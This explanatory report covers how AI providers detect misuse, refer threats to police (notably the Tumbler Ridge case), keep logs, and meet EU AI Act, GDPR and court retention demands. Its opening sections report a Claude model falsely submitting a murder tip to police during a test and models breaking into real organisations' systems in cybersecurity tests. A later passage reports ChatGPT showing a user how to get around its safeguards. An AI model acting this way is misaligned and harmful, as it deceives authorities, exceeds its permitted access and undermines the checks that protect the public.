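The case with the clearest dates involved a model's own action rather than misuse by a customer. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, falsely writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

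*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Because the model acted on its own during a test, the 72 days don't measure how quickly Anthropic catches abusive users. A classifier that looks for customers asking for forbidden help might have found nothing wrong with the instructions. But the case suggests that a provider can have a record of a harmful action for months before anyone finds it.

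Anthropic was also slow to discover that its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for public releases. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

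Anthropic said its review covered more than 141,000 test runs, whereas its reports on abusive customers generally don't state how much it searched. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger, two-stage sweep for models that had reached the open internet. Such totals let outsiders compare the number of incidents found with the amount searched, though the sweep may have missed some.

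### Estimating the accounts that nobody found

Having people read a random sample of exchanges doesn't work well for estimating undetected misuse, because harmful exchanges are too rare. If 1,000 in every 100 million exchanges are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, and the reviewers would read the private conversations of many innocent customers.

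A cheaper method is to compare two detectors that work independently. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds A abusive accounts, the other finds B, and both find the same m accounts, then:

estimated total = A × B / m

Suppose one detector finds 400 abusive accounts and another finds 300, with 120 found by both. The first detector found 120 of the second's 300, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all abusive accounts, the total would be 1,000. Together the detectors found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 accounts, so they would have missed about 420.

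This estimate is too low if the detectors tend to miss the same accounts. Suppose the service has another 1,000 abusive accounts that neither detector can find because their owners send only innocent-looking requests. The counts of 400, 300 and 120 don't change, so the estimate is still 1,000, but there are now 2,000 abusive accounts and the detectors have missed 1,420 of them. Text classifiers often share blind spots, so a provider would get a better estimate by comparing one with a tool that looks only at payments and network addresses.

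Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one detector covers mainly consumer chat and the other mainly the API, few accounts will appear on both lists, however good the detectors are. With 40 accounts in common instead of 120, the formula gives 3,000. The overlap also shrinks if the provider bans each account as soon as the first detector finds it, because the second detector can then no longer find it. Innocent accounts can also raise the estimate. If 100 of the first detector's 400 accounts were innocent and the second had flagged none of them, the corrected total would be 750.

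Accounts that belong to the same operator cause a different problem, because a detector often finds all of them or none. Suppose 100 of the 120 accounts that both detectors found belonged to one ring. Without the ring, the detectors would have found 300 and 200 accounts with 20 in common, which gives an estimate of 3,000 instead of 1,000. A provider should therefore count operators instead of accounts where it can.

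Outside tips could serve as the second detector. All Eyes on Wagner starts from what propagandists broadcast and who pays them, so it is unlikely to miss the same operations as a classifier that reads prompts. If outsiders reported 50 abusive operators and Anthropic had already caught 20 of them, that would suggest a catch rate of about 40% for operations of that kind. The rate would not apply to people writing malware in private, whom outsiders are much less likely to notice. Anthropic could calculate the rate from its own records, but its September report doesn't include the number of tips it received or the number that were about accounts it had already found.

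## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

When a conversation is flagged, the provider can automatically block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model before anyone reads it. Human reviewers may then dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in rare cases, call the police. In 2026, a school shooting in Canada led OpenAI to explain how it decides when to call the police.

### From the flag to the ban

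OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files) are used to flag conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the account's behaviour. They need the context because a description of a shooting may be part of a novel, which earlier chapters in the same chat would show.

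If a reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. A provider can also respond less severely by warning the user, temporarily suspending the account or restricting what the model will do.

Some restrictions depend on who the user is. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a system OpenAI was developing to predict whether a user is under 18. Users of uncertain age would get a more protected version of ChatGPT, and adults could verify their age to use adult features. OpenAI designed these checks, like its vetting of security researchers, to determine what a user may do, not to recognise someone it has already banned.

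Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI then reviews its decision. A novelist who is wrongly banned will probably appeal, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous user, so the provider may not learn of that mistake until someone is hurt.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, as Gizmodo summarised them, ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while plans to hurt others go to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but they may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Some business customers can arrange to receive alerts about their own users.

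### Who may read a flagged conversation

Anthropic's published rules on access are more specific than OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps logs for the covered models for 30 days and states that, by default, none of its staff can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag. A tamper-proof log records every access. Eligible customers can also get audit logs that show access to their data.

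OpenAI's April 2026 account is vaguer. Reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules, but the company does not mention a record of each access or a way for users to see one. It may well keep such a record. Anthropic's log mostly protects against curious or dishonest employees, and customers without their own audit logs must still trust Anthropic to check it.

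OpenAI has also proposed narrower access. In 2025, while fighting the New York Times's demand for users' chats, it described a plan to detect safety problems automatically and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to "a small, highly vetted team" of reviewers. The plan also included encryption that would keep messages private even from OpenAI. Reviewers could then read a flagged conversation only if the automatic system could release it to them, which would be an exception to the encryption.

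### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US companies that learn of apparent child sexual exploitation must report it to the CyberTipline, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains that NCMEC reviews each report and forwards it to the appropriate police force. The law does not require companies to search for such material, but OpenAI searches for it anyway, using a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

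This duty survives ZDR because a private contract cannot cancel a legal obligation. But the law leaves a gap, because a provider that never scanned its ZDR traffic would rarely learn of any abuse material to report.

A report may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child, according to OpenAI (2025). According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. One user or image can lead to several reports, and the total includes supplements to earlier ones, so it is not a count of offenders. The total can also rise because a company improves its scanning or changes its reporting criteria.

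### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI has more discretion over threats of violence. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

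OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026).

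Reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI concluded that the account broke the policy but did not meet the threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" based on what it could see at the time.

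Families of the victims, who are suing OpenAI, however, allege that its own investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders overruled the reviewers because the case did not meet a "higher threshold", as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports.

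These allegations don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account. A threat can be credible without being imminent, and this attack was eight months away. If the investigators judged the threat credible, the main question in the case is whether OpenAI should have required evidence of imminent violence.

Despite the ban, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found the account only after her name became public. Checking everyone's identity at sign-up would make such returns harder, but OpenAI would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The families' lawyers also claim that OpenAI tells banned users how to resume using the service, including ways around a 30-day suspension, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada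 school shooting*.

Most outsiders cannot judge how alarming the chats were. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting and shared the logs, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says it refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. An American journalist has since made some of the conversations public, and they indicate that ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

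### How OpenAI changed its threshold

The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in late February. In a later letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referral more flexible. The company now accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025.

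OpenAI still requires a threat to be imminent, and its April 2026 statement commits it to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has changed what evidence can satisfy this requirement, so much depends on the judgement of the people who apply it. It is hard to predict from the published wording how they would decide a case like this one, with an attack many months away, although OpenAI says it would now make the referral.

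The timing of the change is also unclear. O'Leary wrote on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, that OpenAI had begun to refine the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the attack. If the more flexible criteria were also in force before the attack, OpenAI either did not reassess accounts it had banned under the old ones or reassessed them and missed this one. Reviewing recent bans for violence would be an obvious precaution whenever a provider lowers its threshold, but O'Leary did not commit OpenAI to doing so in the letter.

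O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

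### The case for calling the police sooner, and the case against

British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but it is hard to establish. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so officers would have had some reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously and could have combined it with information that OpenAI lacked. But police already knew that something was wrong, and their visits had not prevented the attack.

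OpenAI cited the shooter's privacy in defending its decision, but its own privacy policy weakens that objection. The policy that covered Canadian users in June 2025 already allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware. The policy left it to OpenAI to decide whether to do so.

Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can accelerate violent thinking and planning, although one leading practitioner cautioned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence. If the specialists are right, a provider that waits for signs of imminent violence before acting may leave a user in conversations that are increasing the danger.

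The main argument against a lower threshold is that providers would report many innocent people. Suppose a service has a billion users, and 100 of them will discuss an attack with the chatbot and carry it out within a year. If reviewers report 90 of these attackers and one in every 100,000 other users, the police will receive about 10,000 false reports, and fewer than 1% of all reports will be about a future attacker. For half the reports to be correct, reviewers could wrongly report only about one user in 11 million.

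A false report can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction or describing an unwanted thought, and a later appeal cannot undo the visit. But a report can be useful even if the person would never have attacked anyone, because police or health workers may find that the person needs help. The harm from false reports therefore depends on how the police respond.

The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Even if that was the motive, a few thousand reports a year would be far fewer than the 126,597 it sent about child exploitation in six months. However, those reports go first to NCMEC, which has staff to assess them, and they often concern material that is itself illegal. Deciding whether someone who talks about violence means it takes more judgement, and the police would need people to do it.

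A lower threshold might also stop people from confiding in chatbots. Many tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone else, and Altman acknowledged in 2025 that a court could force OpenAI to hand over such conversations, which he called "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*). Someone who fears a police visit may keep quiet or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can notice a warning. It is hard to measure how many people would do this, because those who leave or keep quiet rarely say so.

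The arguments on both sides would be easier to assess if OpenAI published how many people it refers to the police and how often the police find a real danger. *Trust & transparency* shows that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026 but has no figure for reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to work with Canada on transparency about those reports.

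### Reviewers who read chats that nobody flagged

People who confide in ChatGPT may have their conversations read by humans even if they never mention violence. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors were helping to improve the model, for example by making it less sycophantic, rather than checking for safety problems. A prompt did not have to break any rule to reach them.

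The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal details from the text. OpenAI acknowledges that the program can miss unusual identifying details. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's past use of ChatGPT, which sometimes indicates where the person lives. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations confidential, apparently unaware that a person might read them.

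Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, two days after Cox's report. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a court certifies the class, they could represent many other users.

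When Cox asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website where it states that humans may review content to "improve model performance". OpenAI was also sued in a separate privacy case over claims that it sent a user's queries to Meta and Google. In August it argued that the user had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It could make a similar argument against the two users.

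That argument would depend on how clearly OpenAI told people about the reviewers. The setting that makes chats eligible for this review is on by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, so many users may never have deliberately chosen it. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first.

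European users may have a stronger complaint. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipients could not identify them. Removing usernames would therefore not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the contractors.

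## How long are logs kept, and why?

How long a provider keeps a record depends mainly on what the record is for. Providers delete most API records within a month or two, because they keep them mainly to check for abuse. They may keep a flagged conversation for years, in case they need it to investigate the account. A saved chat usually stays until the user deletes it. The EU's main privacy law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, while its AI Act will require some of them to keep logs for at least six months.

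### The current periods

Google's rules on keeping logs vary by service. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, and the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers the consumer chatbot. A third set of rules covers Google Cloud, where businesses buy access to models from Google and other companies. The table compares Google's retention periods with the main ones at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Product | Record | Period |
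|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, API and chat | Flagged prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, API and chat | Classifier scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API and chat | Feedback and the data sent with it | 5 years |
| Claude, consumer plans | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
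| Claude, consumer plans | De-identified chats for training, if the user allows it | Up to 5 years |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days, or longer if necessary |
| OpenAI API | Responses saved so that a conversation can continue | At least 30 days by default |
| ChatGPT | Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chats, for safety | Up to 30 days |
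| Gemini API | All prompts and answers, for abuse monitoring | 55 days |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts to most Google models | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud | All prompts and answers for the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini app | Saved chats | 18 months, unless the user changes it |
| Gemini app | Temporary chats, and chats with history turned off | 72 hours |
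| Gemini app | Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 3 years |

The 30 days for an API record start when the provider receives or generates it, but the 30 days for a saved chat start when the user deletes it. ChatGPT can therefore still hold a conversation from 2023 if the user hasn't deleted it, and OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove it once they do.

Most of the limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep abuse logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if it is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people, and it sets no maximum in those cases. Anthropic sets a two-year limit for flagged chats but reserves the right to keep any chat as long as needed to combat violations of its usage policy. A court can also order a provider to keep chats it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI.

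Anthropic's two descriptions of its API are hard to reconcile. Anthropic promises in its help pages to delete prompts and answers within 30 days, which implies that it stores them for some of that time. But it says in its developer documentation that it does not retain them by default, except for covered models. Both could be true if Anthropic deletes ordinary exchanges well before the 30-day limit, but a customer who needs a definite answer should get it in the contract. OpenAI's documentation is also easy to misread. Its summary table lists no stored conversation data for the Responses endpoint, but a note further down gives the 30-day default.

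How long logs are kept for the same model can depend on how a customer buys it. Google keeps logs of every exchange through the Gemini API for 55 days. On Google Cloud, it logs prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier flags them, and it exempts customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement. For one version of Gemini 4 with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, Google may log everything and keep the logs for up to 30 days, but they stay inside the customer's own cloud environment.

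Some of the longest periods apply to employers' own records. On its business plans, Anthropic keeps employees' data indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. For Claude Code and similar apps on employees' own machines, it stores session transcripts for six years by default. Shortening the period permanently deletes data older than the new limit.

### How the periods have changed

Anthropic has shortened some periods and lengthened others. Under an early policy, it deleted business customers' prompts within 28 days and consumers' within 90, and kept data attached to feedback for 10 years. It also kept classifier scores for seven years whether or not a chat was flagged, whereas its current terms apply the seven years to flagged chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, published around the time Claude's iPhone app launched, changed the default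 to 30 days.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the five-year retention period for consumers who let the company train on their chats. It applies only to new or resumed conversations and does not cover business or API customers. Consumers who refused stayed on the existing 30-day terms. At the same time, Anthropic cut the retention period for feedback to five years.

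Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to the terms of online services, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because the new terms allow training unless the user turns it off, but existing users had to pick a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, saying that more real conversations would help it train detectors that flag fewer harmless chats. That is plausible, because a detector needs many examples of ordinary use to learn what not to flag.

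Logging has increased for business customers. *Preview* (Willison, 2024) quotes an email in which Google told developers that it would log paying Gemini API customers' prompts and answers from 13 December 2024 and keep them for 55 days. Google described such logging as standard practice across the industry. An earlier version of Google Cloud's rules let any customer use a form to request an exemption from abuse logging, but the current version no longer mentions the form. In 2026, Anthropic also decided to require 30 days of logs for covered models.

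The companies publish the purpose of each retention period but not why a period is 30 days instead of 20 or 60. One reason to keep logs longer is to detect slow abuse, and a simple model can estimate how much the extra time helps.

### What a longer period buys

Suppose an abuser's account makes 0.2 suspicious requests a day on average, or one every five days, at random times. The provider raises an alert when it finds five such requests in one window, and the window can't be longer than the period for which it keeps its logs. If m is the average number of suspicious requests per window, the chance of an alert in any one window is

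P(alert) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

The five terms in the brackets are for zero to four requests, the cases with no alert. With a 30-day window, m is 6 and the terms add up to 115. Multiplying 115 by e^(−6), which is about 0.00248, gives a 28.5% chance of four or fewer requests, so the chance of an alert is about 71%. With a 7-day window, m is 1.4 and the chance of an alert is about 1.4%.

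Detectors also flag honest users by mistake. Suppose they flag an honest account once every 50 days, perhaps because its owner is a toxicologist. The table gives the abuser's chance of triggering an alert in one window and how many of a million such honest accounts would also trigger one.

| Window | Requests needed for an alert | Chance of catching the abuser | False alerts per million honest accounts |
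|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 | 1.4% | fewer than 1 |
| 30 days | 5 | 71% | about 390 |
| 55 days | 5 | 98.5% | about 5,400 |
| 90 days | 5 | 99.99% | about 36,000 |
| 90 days | 10 | 98.5% | about 20 |

If the provider leaves the threshold at five, a longer window catches more abusers but also flags far more honest users. With 90 days of records, the provider can raise the threshold to ten, which catches more abusers and flags fewer honest users than it could with 30 days. This works because abusers become easier to distinguish from honest users as evidence accumulates.

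A provider with short records still gets many chances to catch a slow abuser, but mostly does so late. Over about four months, the abuser has a 99% chance of triggering an alert in at least one of four 30-day windows and a 22% chance in at least one of seventeen 7-day windows. A window that slides forward each day would do somewhat better than these separate blocks.

The model assumes that the abuser works at a steady, slow pace. A 7-day window would catch someone who makes two suspicious requests a day more than 99% of the time, and a burst of five in one afternoon could be caught with only a day of records. An abuser who knows the rule can stay just below it by making four requests in every window, which comes to about 49 a year with a 30-day window and about 209 with a 7-day window. Keeping records for longer therefore limits how much a careful abuser can do from one account, but it doesn't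 stop them from opening others.

A provider can also count the requests its classifiers have already flagged without keeping the text, by deleting each conversation and keeping its score. It needs the text when it learns only later what to look for, because a new classifier can search last month's prompts only if the provider still has them. The French network of fake news sites ran for at least 11 weeks before Anthropic disrupted it. If a similar operation used the API and was discovered after 11 weeks without any classifier flagging it, 30-day logs would cover less than half of its activity.

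The benefit of longer storage also levels off, while the amount of private data stored keeps growing. In the model, with the alert set at five requests, extending storage from 30 to 55 days raises the chance of detection by 27 percentage points, and extending it from 55 to 90 days adds less than two. A provider with steady traffic stores three times as many private conversations with a 90-day log as with a 30-day one, and nearly all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

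### The EU AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The logging rules apply to the system used for such a purpose. The language model underneath is not high-risk merely because someone has built a hiring tool on it, and an ordinary chat about cooking would fall outside these rules.

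The Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces in *Automatically generated logs*, requires the system's maker to keep those logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions can keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

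The duty covers only logs the company controls. If a software firm sells a hiring tool that runs entirely on its customers' servers, the customers will normally control the logs and have to keep them. If the firm hosts the tool itself, it will control most of the logs.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment did not change the wording of the three logging articles. Some older advice still gives the previous date, including an article from IAPP, an association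 of privacy professionals, about records that small companies are likely to lack.

The postponement could last much longer for existing systems. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system on the market or in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to keep logs under the Act.

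It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside the tool counts as a significant change. An employer may have to do this when a provider retires an old version. A new model can score the same applicants quite differently, which is a good argument that the change is significant, but companies will have an incentive to argue the opposite.

The amendments also let regulators extend storage in particular cases. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order companies to keep whatever data it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. This power covers only systems the office supervises directly.

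### The GDPR's limit

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not specify how many days a company may keep personal data. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, a company may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires. The company chooses the period and must be able to justify it.

A provider usually uses one conversation for several purposes, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for each. Google's legal basis for answering a prompt is its contract with the user. It relies on "legitimate interests" to detect abuse and improve its models, and on consent for some optional features, such as Memory. A user who withdraws consent ends only the uses that depended on it. This is one reason copies of the same chat can expire at different times.

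Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased. A company must comply if it no longer needs the data, or if the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. It can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. When a company relies on legitimate interests, a person can object, and the company must then show compelling reasons to continue. A provider therefore doesn't automatically have to delete evidence of fraud when the person who committed it asks.

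An innocent user whose chat was wrongly flagged has a much stronger case for erasure but may never learn that the provider kept it. There could be many such users. If only 1% of flags were correct, as in the earlier single-classifier example, 99 of every 100 flagged chats in storage would be harmless. Keeping a chat for two years is hard to justify once a reviewer has cleared it. Anthropic's two years are a maximum, so it may delete cleared chats sooner, but its retention terms don't commit it to this.

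The GDPR can still apply to a chat after the user's name is removed. It stops applying only when the data no longer relates to an identifiable person, and someone who describes their illness, employer and town may be easy to identify without an account name. The de-identified chats that Anthropic keeps for up to five years, and the reviewed chats that Google disconnects from accounts and keeps for up to three, probably include many that still count as personal data. Users may find it harder to have those copies erased, because removing the account details makes it difficult to tell whose they are.

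The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not override the GDPR, because the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected and Article 26 makes the minimum subject to data protection law. The GDPR in turn allows companies to keep what another law requires, and in practice it sets no shorter fixed period that would displace the six months. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, treats the six months as a legal baseline for companies' deletion schedules. A company can cite the AI Act as its reason for keeping a log for six months, but after that it has to explain why the system's purpose calls for keeping it longer.

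### An employer that screens applicants

Suppose a retailer uses a provider's model, under a ZDR agreement, to build a tool that scores job applications, and starts using it in January 2028. The retailer is both the system's maker and its deployer, because it developed the tool and put it into service under its own name. The AI Act calls the maker the "provider", so in the Act's terms the provider here is the retailer, not the company that runs the language model. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the Act's definition.

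The ZDR agreement doesn't excuse the retailer from keeping logs, because Article 12 requires its tool to record events. The retailer's own software sends each application to the model and receives the score, so the retailer controls the resulting log and must keep it for at least six months.

The retailer needs its own log with or without ZDR. Without ZDR, the provider would typically delete its copy of a January application by February, and it keeps that copy to look for abuse, not to document hiring decisions. ZDR has the advantage of storing applicants' details in fewer places. Under OpenAI's terms, customers with ZDR also take on any moderation and reporting duties that the law imposes, which is another reason to keep their own records.

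The Act does not list what a hiring tool's log must contain. A sensible entry might include the time, the vacancy, a reference number for the applicant, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the score, and the recruiter's decision. The retailer could keep the CV in its recruitment system instead, under the same reference number. But if it deletes the CV after a few weeks, nobody will be able to check whether a logged score of 41 out of 100 was fair. Keeping the log and the CV for the same period is safer, though it means storing more personal data.

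Suppose an applicant applies on 10 January, is rejected, and asks the retailer on 1 March to erase her data. The retailer can refuse to erase the log because the AI Act requires it to keep the log until at least 10 July. It can't use the Act to justify keeping her details for other purposes, such as a mailing list. After 10 July it must delete the log unless it has a reason to keep it, such as a discrimination claim that she has brought or could still bring.

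Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so the retailer must tell the applicant about the tool. If the retailer later used the tool to choose staff for promotion, it would first have to inform the employees and their representatives.

The retailer depends on the model's provider for some of this information, such as which version of the model produced a score. The amended Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and technical access it will provide. The retailer could use that agreement to require notice of changes to the model, so it can tell whether the same version scored two applicants.

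The retailer should also ask about flagged applications. If a chemist's CV describes research on nerve agents, the provider's classifier might flag it, and under Anthropic's terms the provider could then keep the exchange for up to two years despite the ZDR agreement. The retailer might delete its own log after six months and wrongly tell the chemist that no copy of her application exists. Its privacy notice should explain that the provider may keep flagged applications for longer.

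## What happens to stored logs when courts, police or thieves want them?

A court can override a provider's published retention periods. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. Police can also demand stored chats, and thieves can steal them.

### Keeping chats that users had deleted

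The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company infringed its copyright by training ChatGPT on the newspaper's articles. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and the courts combined many of them in 2025. The publishers needed ChatGPT's logs to prove another allegation, that its answers repeat passages from their articles, which lawyers in the case call regurgitation.

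In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not easily search them. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations before moving them into long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, it would have to decompress billions of chats. The two sides agreed to work from a sample.

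On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs and to set aside those it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats and the answers sent to paying API customers, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

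Wang reasoned that even short-lived data can matter once a lawsuit begins, because losing it may leave a biased sample, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Days later she refused to narrow the order, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. On 26 June Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, also refused. He called it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

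A simple example shows why this would matter. Suppose users delete a third of all chats, and ChatGPT repeats an article in one of every 100,000 surviving chats but in five of every 100,000 deleted ones. The true rate is then

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 5) ≈ 2.3 per 100,000

If the deleted chats contained more copied text than the others, a sample of surviving chats would put the rate too low, at one per 100,000, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. But people also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their employers, so the deleted chats may contain no more copied text than the rest. In that case, losing them would not bias the sample. The judges did not know which was true, and nobody could find out once the chats were gone.

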